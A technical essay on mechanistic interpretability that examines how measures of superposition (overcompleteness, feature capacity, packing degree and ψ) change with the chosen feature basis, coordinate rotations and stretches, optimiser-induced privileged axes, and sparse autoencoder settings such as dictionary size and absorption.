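# How measured superposition depends on the choice of feature basis

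## What superposition measures count and what they assume

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break trained networks into pieces a person can understand. If superposition is common, single neurons are the wrong pieces to study, because each neuron carries parts of many unrelated properties. Researchers would therefore like to measure superposition so that they can compare layers. Several formulas do this, but each requires a list of the properties the layer represents. Nobody starts with such a list for a trained network, so the analyst has to choose a method for producing one.

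### Features as directions

A layer of width m turns each input into a vector h of m numbers, called its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, researchers often take h from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers take their input.

A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents, for example that a text is in French or that a picture contains a dog. In the standard picture each feature has a feature direction, a fixed vector wᵢ in the m-dimensional activation space. If the feature has the value fᵢ on some input, it contributes fᵢ times wᵢ to the activations, and the contributions of all d features add up:

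h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Wf

W is the matrix whose columns are the d directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) bases its account on this additive model. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the map from feature values to activations must be linear.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real layers work roughly like this. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) state it relative to a list of properties. A layer satisfies the hypothesis for that list if there are directions that make the sum approximately right, so the same layer can satisfy it for one list but not for another. Elhage and colleagues had noted in passing that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

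*Toy Models of Superposition* does not fully settle what a feature is. Its working definition is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which the paper admits is slightly circular. The definition is also hard to apply, since such a network is usually not available to inspect. Counting any function of the input as a feature seemed too broad, since "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. Counting only what humans understand seemed too narrow, because a protein-folding model might discover a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised.

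A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the features that overlap it. This is called interference. It does little harm when the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, because two overlapping features are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

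A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. A layer will have such neurons if it represents more features than it has neurons. It will also have them without any superposition if its feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes.

### Overlap and recovery

Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. The first is interference: each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set. The second is recoverability: there must be one decoder, a function from h back to feature values, that recovers every feature in the set to within a tolerance ε. They score recovery feature by feature:

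Rᵢ² = 1 − (mean squared error on fᵢ) / (variance of fᵢ)

Rᵢ² is 1 when the decoder recovers feature i perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting the feature's average. The condition requires every Rᵢ² to be at least 1 − ε. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach this threshold for it, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

This test differs from the one in Elhage and colleagues, who speak of superposition when the matrix WᵀW has no inverse, as must happen when features outnumber dimensions. Suppose a layer has a thousand dimensions and only two features, whose directions are 60 degrees apart. WᵀW has an inverse, so there is no superposition by the older test. Yet the two directions overlap and both values can be read exactly, so the pair meets both conditions of the newer test. Whether a layer has superposition can therefore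 depend on the definition. The overlap also depends on the inner product, which requires a way of measuring lengths and angles in activation space, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes the overlap between feature directions as dependent on that metric.

Both tests assume that W is known. This is harmless in a toy model, where the experimenter supplies the features and can read W directly from the weights. In most trained networks, neither f nor W is known. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own experiments use small networks whose features are known by construction. These networks compress lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a stretch of text.

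### How analysts get directions from a trained network

The usual substitute for the missing W comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that an analyst trains on the activations of the first. It has n units, called latents, usually many more than m. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as an encoder and a decoder:

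z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder computes how active each latent is on the given input. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so many latents can be exactly zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of n fixed directions, the columns of W_dec, plus a constant. These columns are the dictionary and stand in for the unknown feature directions. The autoencoder's *encoder* reads values out of h, which is the *decoder's* job in the definition of superposition.

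Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second adds up the latents' activations and charges for them at the rate λ. A larger λ buys sparser descriptions at the cost of a worse fit. The TopK variant that Gao and colleagues favour drops the penalty. It keeps the k most active latents on each input and sets all others to zero, so the analyst fixes the number of active latents directly. One of their reasons is that the penalty pulls every positive activation towards zero, a distortion that matters for any measure computed from the sizes of activations.

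The analyst has to choose n, and either λ or k, because the training loss cannot determine them. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder that uses one latent per input. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, but it would reveal no structure. Even in a finite dictionary, a latent is not guaranteed to correspond to a feature of the network.

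### Four measures and their inputs

Four quantities turn a list of directions into a degree of superposition, or into something close to one. They draw on quite different inputs.

| Measure | Formula | From the network | From the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcompleteness ratio | d/m | the width m | the number of features d |
| Feature capacity | Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² | W in a toy model; only activations to estimate it from in a trained network | the list of directions and the inner product |
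| Packing degree | size of the largest feature set that meets both conditions, divided by m | the width m | the directions, the features and the inputs they vary over, the tolerance ε, the class of decoders |
| ψ | F/m, with F = exp(H(p)) | the width m and the activations | the dictionary, including n and λ, and the sample of inputs |

The ratio d/m is the easiest measure to state and the least informative. In their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that it counts candidate directions but leaves open whether anything can be read back along them. The ratio is even less informative if the number of latents, n, replaces d. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on a single layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model of width 768.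 The ratio n/m for that layer ranges from 1 to 128, depending only on the dictionary size the experimenters chose.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) introduced feature capacity, which it describes as the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives. Capacity is the squared inner product of a feature's direction with itself, divided by the sum of its squared inner products with all directions on the list, itself included. A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and overlap lowers the value. If three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each pair has an inner product of −1/2, so each feature has capacity 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Two opposite directions on one line have capacity 1/2 each, and the five corners of a pentagon have 2/5 each.

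The capacities in these arrangements add up to exactly the number of dimensions in use, 3 × 2/3 = 2 for the triangle. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the sum can never exceed the layer's width, so it can't be used to count features. Capacity describes how the features on a given list share the space, and computing it requires neither data nor a decoder. However, a good capacity score doesn't guarantee that the features can be recovered. In the triangle, a ReLU decoder recovers any single active feature exactly. But if all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

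Shi and colleagues' packing degree does include recovery. It is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder from a stated class can read to a stated tolerance, divided by the number of dimensions, m. A value above 1 means there are more readable features than dimensions. The value is 0 if no set of overlapping features can be read to that tolerance, and also if the layer's features are perfectly separate.

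### The choice of decoder

A small example from Shi and colleagues shows how much depends on the class of decoders. A one-dimensional layer must store two features. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so h = f₁ − f₂.

A ReLU decoder takes the positive part of h as its estimate of the first feature and the positive part of −h as its estimate of the second. It goes wrong only when both features are active, because they then cancel and it reports neither. That happens with probability p², so for each feature

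R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which approaches 1 as the features become rare. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.99. A linear decoder has no such luck. Half of the variance of h comes from the other feature, and no straight-line rule can remove it, so R² stays at 1/2 however small p becomes. With a tolerance of 0.05 and p = 0.01, the packing degree is 2 for someone who allows ReLU decoders and 0 for someone who insists on linear ones. The layer and its activations are the same in both cases.

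The measurements also depend on the inputs. If each feature is active on one input in ten, with the same ReLU decoder and tolerance, R² drops to 0.89 and the packing degree falls from 2 to 0, though the weights are unchanged. An engineer would still have reason to prefer the shared dimension. If each feature is active with probability p, storing one feature exactly and always reporting the other as absent has an expected squared error of p, while sharing has an error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is below one half.

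In wider layers, decoders differ in how the width they need grows with the number of features active at once. According to results collected by Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of that number. Sparse optimisation, which looks for a short list of active features that explains h, can work with a width roughly proportional to the number, up to a logarithmic factor. A failed linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a feature.

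### Effective features

The fourth measure is the only one of the four designed for networks whose features are unknown. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train a sparse autoencoder, run it over a sample of inputs and add up each latent's activation. A latent's share, pᵢ, is its sum divided by the total over all latents. The measure, F, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Latents that never fire contribute nothing and rare ones contribute little, so the 21,000 active latents in one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M counted as 5,600 effective latents.

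Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same distribution without interference, and ψ = F/m as the number of these "virtual neurons" per real one. They describe a layer with ψ above 1 as compressing with loss. This interpretation relies heavily on the entropy formula, which treats the latents as independent contributors, although in real networks they are often correlated, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The formula also contains no inner products and no test of recovery. Bereska and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features, most of which fire so rarely that F is only 50. If those features were in a layer of 100 neurons, d/m would be 10, indicating heavy superposition, while ψ would be 0.5, indicating none.

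F cannot exceed the number of latents, so ψ cannot exceed n/m, a limit the analyst sets before training. Bereska and colleagues accept that the dictionary's settings affect the result, and they recommend using ψ to compare networks under identical settings rather than as a literal count.

### One layer, two lists

A layer with two neurons illustrates these dependencies. One neuron encodes the number of cats in a picture and the other encodes the number of cars. If the analyst lists those two features, their directions are perpendicular, d/m is 1, both capacities are 1, and the packing degree is 0.

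Now the analyst adds a third property, the total number of cats and cars. The additive model still holds exactly, for instance with the directions (2/3, −1/3) for cats, (−1/3, 2/3) for cars and (1/3, 1/3) for the total. Multiplying each direction by its feature value and adding the results gives the original activations. All three directions overlap. A linear decoder can read all three values without error, since the total is the sum of the two neurons, so d/m is now 1.5. The capacities are about 0.60, 0.60 and 0.67, and the packing degree has risen from 0 to 1.5. Adding more weighted sums of cats and cars would raise the packing degree without limit.

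ψ is open to the same treatment. Suppose a third of the pictures show one cat, a third one car, and a third one of each. A dictionary with one latent per neuron gives ψ = 1. A dictionary with an extra latent reserved for pictures that show both reconstructs the activations just as perfectly, incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, and gives ψ of about 1.5.

The formulas do not rule out "cats plus cars" as a feature. Elhage and colleagues would not have counted it, but that judgment comes from outside the formulas and is less secure than it looks. Prieto and colleagues show that when feature values are so correlated that they vary in at most m independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all of them exactly, because each feature's neighbours help to reconstruct it. They regard this as a genuine form of superposition, and argue that trained networks exploit a looser version of it on real text,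 where "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". The cats-and-cars list is an extreme case of the same arrangement, so anyone proposing a rule strict enough to exclude "cats plus cars" would have to justify keeping "Christmas".

### What a canonical basis would settle

This problem would disappear if one list of features were better justified than all the others. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no rival variants), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Uniqueness would remove the choice between dictionaries that fit equally well. Completeness would exclude a dictionary too small to hold everything the layer represents. Atomicity would exclude the total of cats and cars, provided someone could establish that cats and cars are the smaller units. With a canonical basis, each of the four measures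 would have a definite value once the analyst had also fixed the inputs, the decoder and the tolerance. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

If they do not, it is unclear what a degree of superposition measures. It could be a property of the network, in which case competent analysts using different dictionaries and different but representative inputs should get the same number. It could be a property of the data passed through the network, as the example with p suggests, in which case the number should change when the inputs change and the weights stay fixed. Or it could be a property of the dictionary, in which case the number will change with the dictionary even when the weights, inputs and activations are fixed.

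## Rotating or stretching the coordinate system

An analyst can describe the same layer in different coordinates without changing the network's behaviour, the inputs or the list of features. If doing so changes a measure of superposition, that measure depends partly on how the analyst chose to represent the activations.

### Rotation

Suppose a layer has two neurons and each stores one feature, so that h = (f₁, f₂). The feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives

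h′ = ((f₁ − f₂)/√2, (f₁ + f₂)/√2)

Both neurons now respond to both features, so a measure of superposition that counts features per neuron would double from one to two. But the new feature directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers both feature values exactly. Shi and colleagues use this example to explain why they define superposition in terms of feature directions, regardless of which neurons respond to which features.

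The same holds for any number of features. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, so replacing W with RW changes the inner products from WᵀW to WᵀRᵀRW, which equals WᵀW. Overlaps and feature capacities therefore stay the same. The packing degree also stays the same if the allowed decoders can first undo the rotation, as linear decoders and ReLU decoders with adjustable weights can.

ψ depends on the dictionary, and rotating the activations rotates the best dictionary in the same way. This is because every autoencoder for the old activations has a counterpart for the new ones, with rotated dictionary directions and an encoder that first undoes the rotation. The counterpart's latents have the same values, so the sparsity penalty is the same. Its reconstruction error is rotated but has the same length, so the total loss is also the same. An actual training run can give a different result if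 the analyst uses Adam, a popular optimiser whose steps depend on the axes.

### Stretching

Now let A be any invertible m × m matrix, and replace h with Ah. If the next layer used to multiply h by a weight matrix V, let it multiply by VA⁻¹ instead. Since VA⁻¹Ah = Vh, the next layer computes exactly what it did before. The feature directions become the columns of AW, and their inner products become

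WᵀAᵀAW

which generally differs from WᵀW unless A is a rotation.

Two feature directions of length 1, one 30 degrees above the horizontal axis and the other 30 degrees below it, have coordinates (√3/2, 1/2) and (√3/2, −1/2). Their inner product is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Stretching the vertical axis by a factor of √3 turns them into (√3/2, √3/2) and (√3/2, −√3/2), whose inner product is zero. A linear decoder can read both values before and after the stretch, but each feature's capacity rises from 0.8 to 1 and the packing degree falls from 1 to 0. The pair is in superposition only in the first coordinate system, although the next layer receives the same information and computes the same thing from it in both.

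No stretch can make three directions in a plane all perpendicular to one another, because an invertible map sends a plane to a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. When there are more features than dimensions, some overlap therefore remains in every coordinate system. Shi and colleagues also show that for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared inner products, with each pair counted twice, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, reach this minimum, which is 1.5. A stretch that makes two of them perpendicular leaves the third at 135 degrees to both, and the total rises to 2 once all lengths are reset to 1.

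Stretching therefore preserves the fact that d exceeds m and the minimum overlap this implies, but not necessarily the amount of overlap above that minimum. Even a packing degree above 1 can change. For example, three dimensions can hold the same triangle of directions in a plane, plus a fourth direction at an oblique angle to the plane. If a decoder can read all four features, the packing degree is 4/3. A stretch can make the fourth direction perpendicular to the plane, which leaves three overlapping features and a packing degree of 1.

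Stretching can also change the dictionary, and with it ψ. An analyst could stretch the dictionary along with the activations and keep every latent's value, but the squared error would become ‖A(h − ĥ)‖², which weights errors along the stretched directions more heavily. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this equals the old squared error for every error vector only when AᵀA = I. Retraining on the stretched activations may therefore produce a different dictionary. Even multiplying all activations by the same number matters if λ stays fixed, because with dictionary directions of fixed length, the squared error grows with the square of that number, while the penalty grows only in proportion to it.

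*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained autoencoders on a language model's unembedding vectors, with and without a stretch that equalises their variance in every direction. The model compares these vectors with its final activations to score each possible next word. The paper describes the features from the unstretched vectors as completely different from those found with the stretch and without coherent meaning, and illustrates this with examples.

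### Which changes the architecture allows

How much the choice of coordinates matters depends on whether the network could have computed the same function in the other coordinates. Yao and colleagues argue that if a quantity differs between two settings of the weights that compute the same function, it describes the weights and not the function. The coordinate changes that preserve the function differ between parts of a transformer.

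Layers read from the residual stream and write to it by multiplying with matrices. If that were all, any invertible A could be absorbed into those matrices. But most transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, computes

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢhᵢ / r(h), with r(h) = ‖h‖/√m

where the gains gᵢ are learned numbers, one per coordinate. The gains seem to favour the coordinate axes, but multiplying by them is a linear step, so an analyst can fold them into the next weight matrix. What remains is division by the length of h, up to a constant. A rotation doesn't change the length. A stretch changes it by a factor that varies from input to input: in the 60-degree example, a horizontal activation vector keeps its length and a vertical one grows by 73%. No fixed change to the next layer's weights can correct for that. Scaling all coordinates equally is still harmless,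 because the normalisation cancels it.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) checks the rotation case numerically. When the matrices that read from the stream undid the rotation, the results agreed to about 14 decimal places. When they did not, the rotation changed the network's function.

In the residual stream of a network with RMSNorm, the angles between feature directions are the same in every coordinate system that the architecture allows, so an analyst can compare overlaps within a layer without worrying that an equivalent network would give different ones. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites measurements indicating that the stream's own frame rotates from layer to layer, so an analyst may need to align directions from different layers before comparing them.

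The hidden layers between attention steps are different because they apply a nonlinearity such as ReLU to each neuron separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first instead gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Since the order matters, the surrounding weights cannot in general absorb a rotation. The neuron axes form a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture or the training procedure treats differently from rotated versions of it.

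Even in a privileged basis, the angles between directions can change without changing the network's function. For any positive c, ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by √3 and dividing its outgoing weights by √3 leaves the function unchanged. If the two directions 60 degrees apart belong to the inputs of two ReLU neurons, this rescaling is the stretch that made them perpendicular. The function of a ReLU layer therefore singles out the axes but does not determine how much the directions overlap. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the function determines the overlap but does not single out any axes.

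The coordinates of queries and keys in attention can be changed even more freely. Each attention head scores how relevant one position in the text is to another by taking the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every score the same. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between directions in query or key space are not properties of the model, and that this generally holds for models that encode word positions by rotating queries and keys.

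### The causal inner product

The ordinary inner product may not be the meaningful one, even where the architecture fixes the angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, raise this problem for the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and has an unembedding vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability that the next word is y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the transpose of A⁻¹, gives the same probabilities. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't determine an inner product.

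Some of these changes can be made within the weights of a model with RMSNorm. For example, multiplying one gain in the final normalisation by ten and dividing the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector by ten changes the angles between those vectors but not the model's predictions.

Park and colleagues propose to choose the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. The change from English to French is separable from the change from male to female, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. It is not separable from the change from English to Russian. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says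 little about its value on a separable one. This suggests the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) sets out, it amounts to multiplying the vectors by Σ^(−1/2), a stretch known as whitening, and then taking the ordinary inner product.

Park and colleagues found directions for various concepts in the language model LLaMA-2 and presented evidence that the new inner product respects the relations between concepts. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) later tested one possible benefit of whitening on 17 models and four language pairs, but did not find it.

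The definition has a more basic limitation for measuring superposition. If more than m concepts are all separable from one another, no inner product can make all their directions perpendicular. Park and colleagues assume that a causal inner product exists, which rules out this kind of superposition. If there are m such concepts or fewer, the causal inner product removes their overlap by construction. It may well be a good way to compare concepts, but adopting it fixes the overlap between separable concepts before anything is measured. An analyst can still compute Σ⁻¹ for a model with more than m such concepts, but the resulting inner product would leave some of them overlapping, contrary to the definition.

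### Privileged axes in the residual stream

Some individual coordinates of the residual stream are special in trained transformers, though there is no obvious reason for them to be, since a rotation of the stream can be absorbed into the weights. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of the AI company Anthropic looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had values above 6 or below −6 somewhere in the test text.

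Their main statistic was kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They computed the kurtosis of each activation vector's coordinates and averaged it over many words of text. If features lie along random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations. A high value is evidence of privileged axes, but a value of 3 doesn't prove their absence, since Gaussian feature values would produce it even if the axes were privileged.

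The Anthropic researchers then tested possible causes. The model's original normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and has a separate gain for each one, so it depends slightly on the axes. Replacing it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates made the tails, if anything, heavier. The researchers also considered rounding error, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. But rotating the whole trained model changed its loss much less than changing the random seed did.

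They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. These models performed as well as the original, and kurtosis in the stream fell to about 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates used inside the layers. When each read from and write to the stream had its own rotation, only small tails remained. The tails thus appeared in the coordinates in which the layers stored their weights, and they were large only when the layers shared those coordinates.

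This suggested that Adam was the cause, although the Anthropic researchers didn't claim to have proved it. For each weight separately, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that the problem is squaring each coordinate separately, because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring.

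Adam's first step shows the effect. It moves every weight by almost the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of that weight's gradient. For a gradient of (3, 1), the step lies along a line at 45 degrees to the first axis. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83). Both entries are still positive, so the step lies at 45 degrees in the new coordinates too. In the original coordinates, that step lies along the first axis, so the change of coordinates has turned it by 45 degrees. Plain gradient descent would have followed the gradient in both cases. Only rotations that reorder the axes or flip their signs leave Adam's steps unchanged.

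Singh also trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but they diverged at the first step when trained with Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%.

Two researchers later tested the Adam explanation of the outliers by training a language model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories. With Adam, kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which has no preferred axes, it stayed at about the Gaussian value. Gradient descent needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differed in more than their treatment of the axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a cleaner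 comparison using OrthoAdam, an optimiser that keeps Adam's rescaling but computes the averages in rotated coordinates. OrthoAdam largely eliminated the outliers. Adam is therefore the best-supported explanation, although the comparison with gradient descent used a very small model.

Adam also seems to benefit from the usual axes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse after a random rotation of its parameters. This is compatible with the Anthropic result, because that rotation mixed weights from across the network, while the Anthropic researchers rotated only the activations passing between layers. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotating the weights within each layer did less harm than rotating all of them together.

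### Networks that agree up to a rotation

If Adam tied most features to the axes, two networks trained from different random starts should differ mainly in the order and signs of their coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that they differ by a random rotation instead. McCann compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has width 512. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others, and in most layers its explained variance was negative, meaning it did worse than always predicting the mean. When McCann fitted the rotation that best mapped one copy's activations onto another's and applied it before running the autoencoder, explained variance recovered to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations looked like random draws and were no closer to a reordering of the axes than chance would predict.

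If the claim is right, separately trained networks can have the same overlaps even though their coordinates are unrelated. But the reconstruction scores are weaker evidence of a shared dictionary than they appear. In a smaller network, McCann's autoencoders reconstructed Gaussian noise with a matching mean and covariance almost as well as real activations, with explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Aligning the directions of greatest variance might therefore account for much of the recovery. A stricter test is whether each latent is active on the same inputs in both copies. After rotation, the average correlation was only 0.25 to 0.44, up from nearly zero.

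Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Dictionaries trained separately on two copies matched closely *before* any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the copies differed by a random rotation, even the best match among the roughly 4,000 directions in a dictionary should have a cosine below about 0.2. The autoencoders may have started with the same random directions and stayed close to them, in which case we could learn little about the networks from the match. The rotation clearly removes part of the difference between the copies, but the claim that they differ only by a rotation is too strong. McCann has not tested it on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

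### Privileged axes and feature directions

A privileged axis is not necessarily a feature direction. The Anthropic researchers think outliers align with the axes as a side effect of training, because their rotated models performed just as well without this alignment in the residual stream. A coordinate that is large on almost every input would raise the kurtosis without helping to distinguish between inputs.

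Research that reads the axes individually doesn't find one concept per axis either. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, keep only the sign of each coordinate of the residual stream and define a concept as a set of coordinates whose signs agree across related words. Replacing every magnitude in the final activations with 1 preserved 56% to 94% of top-five next-word accuracy across four language models, while shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced it to zero. In one layer of Gemma 3-4B, their method found 422,645 concepts, typically with 44 coordinates each. Flipping a concept's signs affected the output only once they had flipped a few hundred coordinates.

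These results show that signs carry much information, but they don't show that the original axes are special. The signs of a vector's coordinates in a randomly rotated frame would also reveal much about its direction, and shuffling them would also do damage. Showing that the original axes matter would require the same method to work less well after a random rotation.

Directions other than the axes may also be privileged. Guda (2026) organises the residual stream around the unembedding vector of the word the model is about to predict. That direction changes with the prediction, so it can't supply a fixed list of features.

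Using privileged axes as the feature basis would also fix the result in advance. There are m axes, all perpendicular, so d/m is 1, every capacity is 1 and the packing degree is 0 for any network and any data. The axes of a ReLU layer are unique, which is the first of Leask and colleagues' conditions for a canonical basis. But they are incomplete if the layer has more than m features, and a polysemantic neuron is hardly atomic.

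## Dictionary size and the sparsity penalty

Measuring superposition along the coordinate axes gives every layer the same score, so analysts usually train a sparse autoencoder and use its dictionary instead. The dictionary size and the sparsity penalty they choose can each change the measured degree of superposition, even when the activations stay the same.

### Six directions or nine

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. Suppose a layer of width six has a separate axis for each of three colours and three shapes. Every input shows one shape in one colour, and all nine combinations are equally common. If u is the unit vector for blue and v the unit vector for square, a blue square produces the activations u + v.

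A dictionary made up of the six axes reconstructs every input exactly with two active latents, each with the value 1. A dictionary with nine atoms, one per combination, also reconstructs every input exactly, but with only one active latent, whose value is √2. Its atom for blue squares is (u + v)/√2, and a sparse autoencoder can compute the corresponding latent by adding the blue and square coordinates, subtracting 1, setting negative results to zero and multiplying by √2.

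| | Six atoms | Nine atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty per input | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Largest overlap between atoms | 0 | 1/2 |
| Capacity of each atom | 1 | 1/2 |
| Packing degree, ReLU decoder | 0 | 1.5 |
| Packing degree, linear decoder | 0 | 0 |
| ψ | 6/6 = 1 | 9/6 = 1.5 |

Each of the nine atoms overlaps with four others, two of the same colour and two of the same shape. A linear decoder explains only half of the variance of each combination of colour and shape, because whether an input is a blue square depends on the product of two coordinates. With a ReLU decoder, one analyst would report no superposition and the other 1.5 times as many features as neurons in the layer.

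The training loss is lower for the nine atoms, and no dictionary of any size can do better on these inputs. If atoms have length 1 and there is no constant term, then by the triangle inequality the values of the active latents must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. A single atom pointing in the direction of the input's activations reaches this minimum. The argument holds for any λ, even if the autoencoder trades some reconstruction error for smaller latents. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but with k = 1 it also needs the nine combinations to reconstruct every input. With k = 2, both dictionaries have zero loss, so the loss doesn't favor either one.

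The gap between the two dictionaries grows quickly with the number of colours and shapes. With 100 of each, a layer of width 200 could give each colour and each shape its own axis, and ψ would be 1. A dictionary of combinations would have 10,000 atoms and a ψ of 50.

### Absorption

Colours and shapes vary independently in this example, but many other properties form hierarchies, in which one feature is active only when another is. The word "short", for instance, always starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that a sparsity penalty distorts the dictionary in such cases, even when the features don't overlap.

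Shi and colleagues set out the mechanism for two perpendicular feature directions of length 1, w₁ and w₂. Feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is, and both have the value 1 when active, so the activations are always 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. For any δ between 0 and 1, take a dictionary with the columns

D₁ = w₁ and D₂ = w₂ + δw₁

and an encoder that computes

z₁ = ReLU(⟨w₁ − δw₂, h⟩) and z₂ = ReLU(⟨w₂, h⟩)

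If only feature 1 is active, the latents are (1, 0) and the reconstruction is w₁. If both are active, the latents are (1 − δ, 1), and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, but the penalty on inputs with both features is (2 − δ)λ, which falls as δ rises. At δ = 1 the first latent no longer responds to inputs that contain both features, and the second latent's column supplies both directions. This is called absorption, because the narrower latent has taken over part of the broader feature.

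The cosine between the two columns is δ/√(1 + δ²), which rises from 0 to 0.71 as δ goes from 0 to 1. An analyst who measures overlap from the dictionary would therefore find a large overlap between two features whose directions are perpendicular. At δ = 1, each atom, once scaled to length 1, has a capacity of 2/3 instead of 1. The packing degree in this two-dimensional layer rises from 0 to 1, since a linear decoder can read both latents exactly. ψ changes little, rising only from 0.94 to 0.99 if feature 2 accompanies feature 1 half of the time.

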